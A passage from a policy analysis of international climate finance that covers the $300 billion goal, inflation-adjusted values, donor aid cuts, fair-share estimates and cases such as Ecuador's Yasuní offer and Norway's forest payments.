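Gabbatiss also reports a scenario in which developing countries' own money brings the 2030 total to $265 billion. The scenario starts with the $197 billion and adds $36 billion for their shares in the development banks and $20 billion of private finance mobilised by those shares. That makes $253 billion, so the remaining $12 billion must be direct aid and payments into climate funds.

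The $56 billion connected to the banks will probably count without any new decision by China or Brazil, because governments have already said they intend to count all bank money. The $12 billion will count only if countries declare it, and some may prefer not to. China said in Baku that it had provided and mobilised more than $24.5 billion since 2017. CGD warns that countries in China's position may now have less reason to report such money, since every dollar they declare reduces what developed countries have to raise.

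This scenario doesn't require any new money for recipients, because counting China's existing $4 billion or so a year toward the goal would raise the total by itself. Robertson's complaint is right on this point. The better argument for the provision is that recognition might persuade new donors to give more later.

### Inflation, and why the adjustments do not add up

At 3 percent inflation, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what $217 billion bought in 2024. To keep the full value, governments would have had to promise about $415 billion. The result depends on the rate:

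| Yearly inflation | Who used it | Value of $300 billion in 2024 money ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 percent | The Guardian, from the US average over 15 years | 231 |
| 3 percent | Carbon Brief and CGD | 217 |
| 5 percent | Power Shift Africa, a campaign group | 175 |

The 5 percent rate looks too high for a sum in dollars, since US consumer prices rose by about 2.6 percent a year between 2009 and 2024, even with a severe burst of inflation. The original $100 billion is worth about $146 billion in 2024 money. With the new goal also adjusted to 2024 money, at 3 percent a year, it is still a real increase, but it is about one and a half times the old goal instead of three times.

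It is tempting to deduct all of these amounts from $300 billion in turn, but this gives nonsense. Taking the $220 billion baseline away from the $217 billion real value leaves less than nothing, as if the goal were a cut. The mistake is that the baseline is in 2035 dollars and already includes 3 percent inflation a year, while the real value is in 2024 dollars. With both in the same money, the new part is $58 billion, as in the table of baselines. (The match between the $217 billion real value and Mitchell and Wickstead's corrected baseline is a coincidence.)

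The baselines also overlap. The $250 billion and the $220 billion are alternative estimates of the same quantity, so an analyst can subtract only one of them. The $265 billion already includes the $197 billion, and both are for 2030, five years before the deadline. An analyst who includes developing countries' shares in the banks in the 2035 total also has to include them in the starting point, or an accounting change will look like growth.

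### National pledges and aid budgets since Baku

Nearly all of donors' earlier multi-year climate finance pledges expired in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, added up the pledges that replaced them. The new pledges average $11.8 billion a year for the rest of the decade, about 71 percent less than the earlier total of around $42 billion a year. The article prints some of these amounts with pound signs, but they appear to be in dollars, because its figure for bilateral finance in 2024, 43.9 billion, matches the OECD's dollar figure.

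Only five countries had announced new pledges by November 2026, and Britain was the only large donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had not, and nobody expects a pledge from the United States. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) had counted seven new pledges since 2024 and described them all as increases, which is hard to reconcile with Carbon Brief's report that Britain is halving its climate finance.

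The 71 percent fall in pledges may overstate the fall in spending, because the total counts countries that have not announced anything as zero, and two of them, Germany and Japan, will certainly spend something. The old pledges were a fairly good guide to spending, since they came to $42 billion a year and bilateral finance was $43.9 billion in 2024. So far, the main loss to recipients is the ability to plan.

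Aid budgets are a better guide to the size of the cuts. NRDC reports that total aid fell by 8.5 percent in 2024 and by 23.3 percent in 2025, the largest drop on record. It also reports that forecasters expect a further fall of 6.9 percent in 2026. The United States accounted for 70 percent of the 2025 fall. If bilateral climate finance shrank at the same rate as aid after 2024, it would be about $31 billion in 2026. Many donors have tried to protect climate spending within smaller budgets, so the true figure may be higher.

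Either way, the path to $197 billion assumed $50 billion of bilateral finance and export credits from 2025 onwards, and that now looks unlikely.

### The development banks

The banks, by contrast, increased their climate finance for low- and middle-income countries by 21 percent in 2025, to a record $103 billion, NRDC reports. That finance needs to grow by only about 3 percent a year to reach $120 billion in 2030.

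The $103 billion figure for 2025 is not comparable with the OECD's figures. It is a 21 percent rise, which implies about $85 billion in 2024, but the OECD counted $71.3 billion for that year. The gap is probably due to differences in the countries and projects included. If the ratio between the two totals stays the same, the OECD's figure for 2025 will be around $86 billion.

The World Bank is the largest of these lenders and the most exposed to American pressure, as the United States is its biggest shareholder. In 2023 its president promised that climate finance would make up 45 percent of its funding by 2025, and it reached 48 percent. The Trump administration campaigned against the target for months, and the bank dropped it at the end of June 2026. Gabbatiss's *Q&A* (2026) describes the decision as a compromise, because other shareholders saved the bank's climate action plan, which now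 continues indefinitely. A group representing about 100 developing countries had written in support of climate lending.

The bank also kept separate targets for its branches: 45 percent until 2028 for the fund for the poorest countries, 30 percent until 2030 for the main lending arm, and 35 percent until 2030 for the branch that invests in companies. These targets limit any decline, but the bank could meet all three and still fall well below 48 percent.

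Gabbatiss estimates that the World Bank would have to increase its climate finance from $39.2 billion to $60 billion by 2030 to keep supplying half of the banks' total. NRDC puts the World Bank Group's climate finance at more than $50 billion in 2025, probably because its figure includes the branch that invests in companies. On that basis, the required increase would be about a fifth at most. Thwaites hopes that the dropped target will prove "mostly a symbolic victory" for the United States, but he also says that the $300 billion goal does not add up if the banks pull back.

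The UN climate funds are ahead of schedule for now. They approved $3.9 billion of projects in 2025, against a 2030 target that NRDC calculates at $5.7 billion. Approvals rise after donors refill a fund and fall as it runs low, so one good year is weak evidence of a trend. When the Global Environment Facility, one of the older funds, asked for money in April 2026, donors pledged $3.9 billion over four years, its lowest total in 20 years. Even if the UN funds met the 2030 target, they would supply less than 2 percent of the $300 billion.

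### Finance at COP31

The Antalya conference of November 2026, the second since Baku, produced no new money on a scale that affects the goal. The main political text failed because the EU and others insisted on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak language on finance. Its failure is therefore poor evidence about donors' willingness to pay.

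In a separate decision on finance, governments agreed to hold workshops in 2027 and 2028 on delivering climate finance, and ministers will meet to discuss progress towards the new goal. According to Palmuu, developed countries first opposed any text, then secured a clause that the discussions should be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive". Under that clause, governments cannot use the workshops to hold a donor to a particular sum.

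Governments also failed to settle a related target. In 2025 they had called for at least tripling adaptation finance by 2035, without naming a baseline year. If donors met an earlier promise to double it by 2025, tripling would mean about $120 billion. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) lists indecision over that figure among developing countries' complaints. Hong's *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* (2026) reports that these countries' negotiators argued they could not plan against a goal with no baseline and no yearly path. The same objection applies to the $300 billion goal.

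The largest sum reported from Antalya came from outside the talks. *COP31 Antalya* (Climate Solutions News, 2026) reports that British, Norwegian and Canadian development lenders agreed to direct $10 billion to climate projects in emerging markets by 2030. Over four years, that averages $2.5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the $300 billion annual goal, and the lenders might have invested some of it anyway.

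### Whether the goal is still reachable

WRI thinks the goal is within reach. The banks have promised to provide $120 billion and mobilise another $65 billion of private money by 2030. WRI adds $10 billion from climate funds, which leaves $105 billion for bilateral finance, more than twice its 2024 level. But the banks would have five more years to grow before the deadline. WRI cites an expert estimate that $60 billion of new capital over ten years could raise their lending for climate and nature to $240 billion a year. Together with the private money it attracts, that lending could pass $300 billion without any bilateral finance.

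The required growth is also slow by past standards. To reach $300 billion from the $165 billion that would have counted in 2024, finance has to grow by 5.6 percent a year, while the OECD total grew by about 11 percent a year between 2016 and 2024. The 2024 rise in private finance was the largest since 2016, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

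The sceptical case rests on politics. *Salvaging the Roadmap to 1.3t* (2026), by the American climate policy group C2ES, argues that donors are deliberately moving money away from climate finance and that voters and financial markets now penalise spending abroad. If so, the cuts are not temporary, and shareholders who are cutting aid may not give the banks $60 billion of capital either. Even Thwaites's *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (2026), written two years after the deal, describes funding as a long way off the goal.

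Three scenarios for 2035 show what the disagreement depends on. In the favourable one, the banks keep their promise for 2030 and then increase their climate finance by 5 percent a year, they mobilise their target of 54 cents of private money per dollar they provide, and bilateral finance stays at its 2024 level in cash terms. In the middle one, the banks' finance grows just as fast, but they mobilise only 38 cents per dollar, as they did in 2023, and bilateral finance stays at the $31 billion implied by the aid cuts. The poor one is the same as the middle one, except that the banks' finance stays at its 2025 level. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

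| Source in 2035 | Favourable | Middle | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development banks | 153 | 153 | 103 |
| Private money the banks mobilise | 83 | 58 | 39 |
| UN climate funds | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Bilateral finance | 44 | 31 | 31 |
| Private money it mobilises | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 296 | 255 | 184 |
| Delivery ratio | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The favourable total is close enough to $300 billion that China's voluntary contributions could make up the difference. However, these totals use the banks' own figures. If the official count keeps using the OECD's narrower basis, the favourable total falls by about $38 billion.

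The middle scenario seems the most likely. Private investment was the part of the $100 billion that fell short in 2020, so it would be unwise to assume the banks will reach a ratio they have not yet achieved. Continued growth at the banks is more plausible, given their 2025 record. The banks also have the most influence on the result. If they grew by 8 percent a year and mobilised 38 cents per dollar, they would pass $300 billion without help from aid budgets.

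If the goal were met in that way, little of the money would be grants. If grants keep their average shares from 2016 to 2022 (9 percent of development bank finance, 39 percent of bilateral finance and 54 percent of climate fund money), the favourable scenario includes about $34 billion of grants in 2035. That is worth $25 billion in 2024 money, less than the $29.7 billion in grants that recipients got that year. Applying these shares to 2024 gives a slightly low figure, so the safest reading is that grants would not grow in real terms even if the headline goal were met.

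Donors could also raise the total by taking money from other aid. Mitchell and Wickstead calculate that if donors increased the share of development finance going to climate projects from 23 percent in 2022 to half, climate finance would reach almost $450 billion in 2035. Spending on health, education and other aid would fall by more than a third in real terms. Because governments left "new and additional" out of the decision, the shifted money would still count, and donors would exceed the goal by almost half.

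## Which countries paid, which stopped, and why

The OECD publishes only group totals for climate finance, so researchers have estimated what each government contributed. By their estimates, five governments supply about three-quarters of the public money. A budget cut by any of them can therefore change the world total.

### Five donors

ODI estimated each developed country's climate finance contribution for 2023. Like the OECD, it credited donors with part of the development banks' and climate funds' money, but left out private investment because it could not trace that money to individual donors. The total was $98.2 billion, of which Japan, the United States, Germany, France and Britain provided $73.1 billion.

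These figures are commitments rather than payments. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched the commitments in official databases to payment records and found that developed countries paid $60.4 billion in 2024, 59 percent of the $101.6 billion of public finance in the OECD's count. Governments and EU institutions paid $32.1 billion directly, about 73 percent of the official bilateral figure. Development banks paid $26.8 billion, or 53 percent of the lending that the OECD credited to developed countries.

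Most of that gap is probably due to delay, because commitments had grown quickly and payments follow over several years. But ODI cites research showing that a smaller share of committed money is paid out for climate projects than for other official finance, which suggests that some climate projects stall or never happen.

### Fair shares

ODI also calculates how much of the $100 billion each country should have provided. Its formula averages three measures:

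$$S_i = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{Y_i}{Y}+\frac{E_i}{E}+\frac{P_i}{P}\right)$$

Here *S*ᵢ is country *i*'s fair share in billions of dollars, *Y*ᵢ is its national income, *E*ᵢ is its carbon dioxide emissions since 1990, and *P*ᵢ is its population. *Y*, *E* and *P* are the totals for the 23 developed countries. A country with 12 percent of the group's income, 9 percent of its emissions and 6 percent of its people would owe 9 percent, or $9 billion.

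| Donor, 2023 | Fair share ($ billion) | Provided ($ billion) | Provided ÷ fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10.6 | 22.3 | 2.10 |
| United States | 44.7 | 18.4 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 8.2 | 14.4 | 1.75 |
| France | 5.3 | 12.0 | 2.26 |
| Britain | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.04 |

The United States fell $26.3 billion short of its share. The other four gave $24.7 billion more than their shares, which almost made up for it. Fifteen of the 23 countries met their shares in 2023, up from 12 the year before.

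The choice of measures affects the results. Counting emissions only from 1990 favours countries that industrialised early. A population measure charges every resident the same amount, rich or poor, so dropping it would increase the American share. The Guardian (2022) divided the goal by emissions since 1850 alone and found the United States $32.3 billion short in 2020 and Britain $1.4 billion short, with Japan, France and Germany still in surplus. The British shortfall is partly due to timing, since ODI also found that Britain first met its share in 2023.

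Governments have never endorsed any of these percentages. But NRDC's Thwaites says the United States falls far short on almost every measure, and the two estimates above support his claim.

Japan's and France's high scores are less reliable because ODI counts loans at face value. *Seven charts showing how the $100bn climate-finance goal was met* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that nearly a fifth of Japan's climate lending in 2021 and 2022 was on market terms. Japan financed 13 of the 20 largest bilateral projects, including $7.6 billion of loans for eight rail and metro systems in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines. Many of its projects require the borrower to hire Japanese companies. The borrowers did get their railways, but Japan can expect to recover much of the money and win export orders.

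### The United States since 2009

American climate finance has risen and fallen with changes of president. The Obama administration reported about $7.5 billion for 2010 to 2012, a quarter of the $30 billion that developed countries had promised for those years. Congress had appropriated about $4.7 billion of the reported total, and the rest was mostly lending and insurance from government agencies that support investment and exports. Under a formula ODI developed later, the American share would have been $13.4 billion.

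In Paris in 2015, the United States promised to double its adaptation grants to about $800 million a year by 2020. Congress approved no money specifically for the Green Climate Fund during the Obama years, so officials took the first $1 billion from a general foreign aid account.

Donald Trump stopped payments to the Green Climate Fund in 2017 and asked Congress to end most climate aid. Congress partly refused and kept paying into older bodies such as the Global Environment Facility, so direct American climate finance stalled during Trump's first term but did not disappear.

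Joe Biden promised $11.4 billion a year in US climate finance by 2024. Direct US finance more than tripled between 2021 and 2022, which Gabbatiss calls by far the biggest increase from any donor that year. Biden's officials reported $5.8 billion for 2022 and more than $11 billion for 2024, so by their own count they nearly kept the promise.

They did so with little help from Congress, which approved only about $1 billion a year specifically for international climate programmes. The administration found the rest by steering general aid towards climate projects and having the lending agencies finance more of them. This was legal and quick, but because no law reserved that money for climate projects, the next administration could redirect or stop much of it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

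Trump revoked Biden's climate finance plan in January 2025. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would end 82 percent of programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency, which closed in July. The White House then proposed a 2026 aid budget 48 percent below the 2025 level. Gabbatiss describes direct climate finance as "effectively eliminated". ODI puts the loss at around $11 billion, about a quarter of all bilateral climate finance in 2024. The administration also cancelled the outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund.

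The official statistics will understate the drop in new American money. About three-quarters of American climate finance in 2021 and 2022 came through multilateral institutions, mainly the World Bank, compared with about a third for Japan, Germany and France. The United States still holds its shares in these banks, so analysts who attribute bank lending to shareholders will continue to credit it with billions of dollars a year. It could therefore still rank among the largest donors while paying very little new money.

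That also makes the American record somewhat better than the history of broken pledges suggests. Capital that earlier governments paid into the banks supports lending for decades, and a hostile president cannot easily take it back.

### Britain, Germany, France and Japan in late 2026

Britain is the only one of the five with a new multi-year climate finance pledge, and it is halving its climate finance. It had exceeded its previous target of £11.6 billion over five years. The cut follows a decision to reduce aid by two-fifths relative to national income, from 0.5 percent in 2024 to 0.3 percent in 2027/28. If both figures are on the same basis, climate finance is being cut by a slightly larger proportion than aid overall, even though ODI had listed Britain in 2025 among the countries protecting climate spending.

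Relative to national income, Britain is cutting aid more than the United States is. The Center for Global Development calculated that, under the two governments' plans, British aid would fall by 0.4 percentage points of national income between 2020 and 2027, and American aid by 0.1 points. The United States had much less to cut by this measure because it gave only 0.24 percent of its income in 2023.

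Germany pledged at least €6 billion a year from its federal budget by 2025. It exceeded that amount in 2022 and 2024 but provided only €4.7 billion in 2025 (Wettengel 2026, *Germany misses international climate finance target amid budget cuts*). Its delivery ratio in the target year was therefore 0.78. Zaremba (2026, *Sechs-Milliarden-Euro-Zusage*) blames deep cuts to the development ministry's budget and expects the trend to continue. The ministry's announcement, *Internationale Klimafinanzierung 2025* (BMZ 2026), calls Germany a reliable partner and emphasises its growing use of loans and private investment.

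Germany's missed pledge is more informative than the American cancellations. No hostile government had taken office, the pledge was specific, and one country was responsible for it. ODI had also named Germany, along with Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, as a leader in both the quantity and the quality of climate finance. Despite their records, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, which provided 94 percent of the group's climate finance in 2023, have all since planned aid cuts.

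France cut aid by 37 percent in its 2025 budget, and the government proposed a further 19 percent cut for 2026. Together these would leave French aid at about half its 2024 level. ODI found that France no longer treats climate as a priority for its aid. ODI also includes Japan among the countries that announced aid cuts in 2024 or 2025, but found no official figures for Japan's future aid budget.

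| Donor | Aid as % of national income, 2023 and 2024 | Aid plans | New climate pledge by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.44, 0.39 | No published figures | No |
| United States | 0.24, 0.22 | 48 percent cut proposed for 2026 | No, and none expected |
| Germany | 0.79, 0.67 | 30 percent cut proposed for 2025, another 10 percent by 2028/29 | No |
| France | 0.50, 0.48 | 37 percent cut in 2025, another 19 percent proposed for 2026 | No |
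| Britain | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.3 percent of income by 2027/28 | Yes |

Before the Antalya conference, the EU said not to expect new pledges there. Developed countries must submit projections of their public climate finance to the UN by the end of 2026, according to Hartzell's *Climate Finance Commitments Tracker*. A projection is a weaker commitment than a pledge, but it would at least give recipients a number to plan with.

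According to ODI's 2025 review, Denmark, Luxembourg and Norway had pledged to maintain their aid levels, and Australia, Iceland and Ireland had budgeted for increases. Together these six countries provided only about 6 percent of public climate finance in 2023, so they could not replace even one of the largest donors.

### How aid budgets limit climate finance

Most climate finance comes from the aid budgets of a few rich states, as Carbon Brief's *COP29* explains. A president or climate minister announces a sum at a summit, often covering five years. The finance ministry sets a ceiling for all aid, usually one year at a time, and parliament votes on it. The aid ministry then divides the money among health, refugees, food, climate and other programmes. If the ceiling falls, the government can keep its climate pledge only by cutting other programmes more.

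The people who make the promise are rarely the ones who decide whether to pay it. In *What you need to understand about climate and development in 2026* (Chase-Lubitz, 2026), Thwaites notes that finance ministers make the key decisions but seldom attend climate conferences in large numbers. He also senses that no government wants to be the first to announce a new pledge. Waiting makes sense for each donor, since a joint goal does not penalise a country for it.

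Total aid fell by a record 23.3 percent in 2025. By NRDC's figures, American cuts account for about 16 percentage points of that fall and cuts by all other donors for about 7. Aid also fell in 2024, and if it falls again in 2026 as forecast, it will be about 35 percent below its 2023 level.

The other donors' cuts were also serious. Rivera and colleagues calculate that 64 percent of bilateral climate finance in 2024 came from countries that have since cut aid or plan to. The United States accounts for roughly 25 percentage points of that, and other countries account for almost 40.

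Governments mostly give defence and tight budgets as their reasons. Free Malaysia Today reported that the EU, with its budgets already strained, was trying to raise military spending because of wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Experts who spoke to Gabbatiss also mentioned the rise of the far right. ODI reviewed official budget announcements and found that many were framed as a response to American cuts or to doubts about security alliances, but documents from 2023 and 2024 showed that some of these trends had begun earlier. The American withdrawal seems to have sped up the retreat and given governments a justification for it, but not to have started it.

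In some places, climate finance has not fallen as fast as aid. The EU and its member states provided €32.3 billion of public climate finance in 2025 and mobilised €9.3 billion of private money, according to the Council of the EU's *Council publishes 2025 international climate finance figures* (2026). Some of the public money probably came from budgets that parliaments approved before the deepest cuts.

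### What predicts how much a country gives

Countries that give more aid as a share of income have generally made more progress towards their fair share of climate finance. Ranking ODI's 23 countries on these two measures gives a rank correlation of 0.81 for 2023 (1 would mean identical orders). Some correlation is to be expected, because bilateral climate finance is mostly aid. Ireland is an exception, ranking sixth for aid but sixteenth for climate finance. France and Japan rank much higher for climate finance than for aid, partly because aid statistics count only the grant equivalent of their loans.

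Among rich countries, income is a much weaker guide to which ones paid their share. Americans have higher average incomes than people in Japan, Germany, France or Britain, but the United States was the only one of the five that didn't pay its full share.

*Donors and Domestic Politics* (Tingley, 2010) also used yearly data on rich donor countries and found that aid as a share of the economy tends to fall as governments become more conservative. The effect appeared in aid to low-income countries and multilateral bodies but not to middle-income countries, plausibly because aid to middle-income countries serves commercial and strategic interests that both left and right want to protect.

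The American record fits this pattern closely, but the European record does not. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government set Germany's €6 billion target, and a Labour government is cutting British aid to 0.3 percent of national income. Party seems to matter most where the parties disagree about climate change. In Europe, pressure on public budgets has recently mattered more.

Other studies examine who gets the money. The best known, *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000), covered aid from 1970 to 1994 and found that colonial history and political alliances, measured by UN votes, explained who received aid at least as well as poverty or good policy did. A badly run former colony could receive more than an equally poor country with better policies and no colonial tie. Nordic donors responded more to need.

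Climate aid seems to follow need a little more closely. Weiler, Klöck and Dornan (2018), in *Vulnerability, Good Governance, or Donor Interests?*, studied bilateral adaptation aid from 2010 to 2015. Countries more exposed to physical climate risks tended to receive more, as did better-governed ones, but donors also favoured countries where they had economic interests, such as trade.

Recent budget documents suggest that donors are becoming more explicit about their self-interest. ODI reports that Australia is concentrating its aid on the Indo-Pacific, that Italy and the Netherlands are focusing on African and Middle Eastern countries to reduce migration, and that Japan uses aid to build ties with like-minded states. Such policies put recipients with nothing to offer on trade, security or migration in a weak position, however great their need.

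### What voters say they would support

Survey experiments suggest that many voters support sending money abroad under certain conditions, so voter opposition alone may not explain the cuts.

Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary climate agreements that differed in features such as household cost, which countries paid, how many took part and what happened to countries that broke the rules. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each. The household cost ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $53 to $267 a month for an American household.

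Voters' support for climate agreements fell as the cost rose. It increased when more countries took part, when the agreement included a small sanction for countries that missed their targets, and when it shared costs according to familiar ideas of fairness. Agreements were less popular when only rich countries paid than when rich countries paid more than poor ones. The $100 billion goal had few of the features voters liked. Only rich countries had to pay, they had no agreed shares, and those that paid too little faced no sanction.

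*Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) surveyed 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States about a scheme that would cap world emissions, sell permits to companies and use the revenue to pay every adult in the world about $30 a month. After being told what the scheme would cost a typical person in their own country, about three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it.

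The researchers then used a list experiment to test whether people were just giving a respectable answer. Respondents said how many statements on a list they agreed with, but not which ones, so they could hide an unpopular opinion. Support for the scheme was about as high as in direct questions. This is good evidence that the answers were sincere, but people can sincerely support a policy and still rank it below many others.

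### Why that support has not become budgets

One reason is that survey respondents judged worldwide schemes with rules for everyone, while a parliament voting on an aid budget decides only what its own country pays, without knowing whether others will pay too. The preference for wide participation that Bechtel and Scheve found could therefore make voters supportive of a global scheme but doubtful about their own country's payment.

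Another reason is that voters in donor countries can't easily see the benefits of climate finance, but they can see cuts to hospitals or defence. People who support transfers abroad may never change their vote over them, while a smaller group of strong opponents might. Misconceptions about how much is spent also work against aid. Polls by the health research group KFF have repeatedly found that Americans think foreign aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, when the true share has been around 1 percent.

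Inability to pay is a weaker explanation. The Center for Global Development's *How Much Climate Finance?* points out that governments worldwide had committed about $17 trillion to the Covid response by September 2021, and that donors had committed around $260 billion to the war in Ukraine by July 2023. Both sums are far larger than the climate goal, so rich countries could clearly have paid more. But most of the Covid money protected the voters of the governments that spent it, and European donors saw Ukraine as a matter of their own security. The comparison therefore does little to show that governments would find money for distant emergencies as they do for those that threaten their own people.

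According to NRDC, governments used to announce new climate finance pledges with fanfare at summits but have buried recent ones deep in policy documents. NRDC suspects that governments now see such pledges as a possible liability at home. If so, politicians may be underestimating voters' support for climate finance. Pledges that few voters have heard of are also easier to cut.

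## Payments for leaving resources unused, and funds with fixed contributions

Most climate finance pays for projects such as solar farms or flood defences. A few schemes instead pay a country to stop doing something profitable, which is closer to compensation. Donors have sometimes paid in full when they could check the results first, but they paid almost nothing when Ecuador asked for the money up front. An older fund, which protects the ozone layer, assigns each donor a fixed share of its costs and has collected most of what it was owed.

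### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil untouched beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, if other countries paid Ecuador half of the income it would give up. The *Yasuni 2012 annual financial report* (2013) from UNDP, the UN agency that helped run the scheme, valued the oil at $7.2 billion at 2007 prices. Ecuador asked for half of that, $3.6 billion, over 13 years. The scheme became known as Yasuní-ITT, after the initials of the oil fields.

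Americas Quarterly reports that the plan would have prevented 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which works out at a modest $9 a tonne. The true cost per tonne would have been higher, because other oil producers would probably have pumped more to replace part of the lost supply.

Donors had to pay up front, into a trust fund that Ecuador and UNDP opened in August 2010. Ecuador promised to issue certificates for large contributions and repay the money if a later government drilled. By the end of 2012 the fund held only $6.5 million, according to Michigan Public (2013). When Correa ended the scheme in August 2013, donors had paid $13 million and pledged $116 million, Americas Quarterly reports. Ecuador's fundraising team had spent $7.3 million since 2010, more than half of what it brought in.

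The $13 million that donors paid is 0.4 percent of the $3.6 billion Ecuador asked for and about 11 percent of what donors pledged. Only the 11 percent measures delivery, because nobody had promised the $3.6 billion. The pledge total is also uncertain. Four months before the initiative ended, Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013) gave a total 26 times what donors eventually paid. That total probably included debt relief and aid projects that never passed through the fund.

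Correa blamed the donors, saying "We weren't asking for charity" in the speech that PBS (2013) reported. Michigan Public's reporter thought the pitch could sound a bit like blackmail: "Pay us or we'll shoot the trees." Germany's parliament had backed the idea in 2008, but Dirk Niebel, who became development minister the next year, refused to pay into the fund. He worried that other countries would also demand money for not drilling.

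The offer was also weak as a contract. Any later president could have drilled, and the promise of a refund came from a government that had defaulted on its foreign debt in 2008. These risks would have put off even a donor who liked the idea. Ecuador also had reason to lose interest, because the oil price rose from about $70 a barrel in 2007 to about $100 in 2013 while the sum it asked for stayed the same.

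The state oil company began pumping in 2016. In August 2023, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling there, with no foreign payment on offer.

### Norway's payments to Brazil and Indonesia

Norway reversed the order and paid for forest protection after the results came in. In 2008 it promised Brazil up to $1 billion by 2015 if deforestation in the Amazon stayed low. The money went into the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's development bank runs. Brazil worked out the most it could ask donors for in a given year with a simple formula:

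$$\text{ceiling} = (A - D) \times 367 \times \$5$$

Here *A* is the average number of hectares cleared per year over an earlier ten-year period, *D* is the number cleared in the year being assessed, 367 is the assumed tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare of forest, and $5 is the price per tonne. Brazil could therefore claim up to about $1,800 for each hectare saved. If clearing fell a million hectares below the average, it could claim up to about $1.8 billion for that year, far more than Norway had offered for the whole period. The formula did not oblige anyone to pay what Brazil could claim.

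Norway finished paying the $1 billion on time in 2015, a delivery ratio of 1. The promise was easier to keep because deforestation had already fallen by more than half between 2004 and 2008, before the agreement began. Norway was partly rewarding Brazil for policies Brazil had adopted anyway.

The arrangement broke down in 2019, when deforestation rose and President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw the fund. Norway stopped paying, and money already in the fund sat unused. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund when he returned to office in January 2023. NewsinEnglish.no reported that Norway resumed its contributions after deforestation fell by about half. In 2024, Norway's Office of the Prime Minister announced a further payment of about $60 million for a 31 percent fall in deforestation over the previous year (*Norway to provide NOK 670 million to Brazil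 following reduction in deforestation*).

Norway offered Indonesia the same amount in 2010, up to $1 billion, but Indonesia has received much less. Norway paid for preparatory work, and in 2011 Indonesia suspended new permits to clear primary forest and peatland. But deforestation stayed high for several years, so there were no results to reward. The two governments eventually agreed on a first results payment of $56 million for 11.2 million tonnes of avoided emissions. Norway had still not paid it in September 2021, when Indonesia ended the agreement, citing the delay.

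Norway and Indonesia signed a new agreement a year later. Norway then paid the $56 million and about $160 million more by 2024, bringing results payments to roughly a fifth of the original offer after 14 years. Most of the shortfall arose because Indonesia was slow to achieve the reductions Norway had promised to pay for, so it was not a default. But Indonesia had to wait for the $56 million while officials argued over how to transfer it, even though both sides had agreed on the result and the price.

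Norway has been an unusually steady donor overall. Development Today's *PM Støre expands Norwegian tropical forest commitment to NOK 85 billion* (2024) reports that the government added NOK 44 billion (about $4 billion) to its forest programme and extended it from 2030 to 2035. Few other countries have spent as much on paying for resources to be left unused, so Norway's record may be a poor guide to what a larger group of donors would do.

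### Partnerships to close coal plants

The coal transition partnerships are much larger. In each, rich countries promise money to help a developing country move from coal to cleaner power. South Africa agreed to the first in 2021, for $8.5 billion. Indonesia followed in November 2022, for $20 billion, and Vietnam a month later, for $15.5 billion. Private banks and investors were supposed to supply about half of the Indonesian and Vietnamese totals. The donors planned to arrange the money within three to five years.

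Hardly any of this money was compensation in the ordinary sense. Grants made up about 4 percent of South Africa's original $8.5 billion and a smaller share of the public money for Indonesia. Most of the rest came as loans, many at or near market rates, and as guarantees and investments. A loan for a solar farm does not replace the future income a country gives up when it closes a coal plant early.

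South Africa's Komati power station shut down in October 2022. The World Bank arranged $497 million, only $10 million of it as a grant, to convert the site and help its workers. South Africa was short of electricity at the time, and it later decided to keep three other old coal stations open until 2030, years beyond their planned closing dates. More grants might have made closure easier to accept, but they would not have ended the electricity shortage.

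Payment has also been slow. More than two years into the programme, lenders had provided only about $1 billion of the $20 billion. In early 2025 Hashim Djojohadikusumo, Indonesia's climate envoy, called the partnership a failure and complained, exaggerating, that none of the money had arrived.

In October 2021 the Clean Technology Fund, which the World Bank runs, endorsed a related $2.2 billion programme to speed up the move away from coal in six countries, including South Africa and Indonesia. Climate Funds Update reports that the programme had approved only four projects by December 2025. Donors had by then paid in all of the $9.07 billion they had ever pledged to the fund, which had approved $6.47 billion of spending. The delay therefore came mostly from preparing and agreeing projects. Closing a coal plant involves its owners, its lenders, the grid operator and the government, and any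 of them can delay the deal.

The United States left all three partnerships in March 2025. It withdrew roughly $4 billion, most of it commercial lending and investment, which was about 9 percent of the combined $44 billion. South Africa lost about $56 million in grants. The other donors stayed, and some increased their offers. This outcome was better than that of the American cancellations at the Green Climate Fund, mainly because there was less grant money to lose.

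### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) in November 2025 to pay countries every year for forest that is still standing. *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, describes the original plan. Governments and philanthropists would supply $25 billion in loans and guarantees, and private investors another $100 billion. Managers would invest the money, largely in emerging markets, pay the lenders interest, and give the rest to countries with tropical forest.

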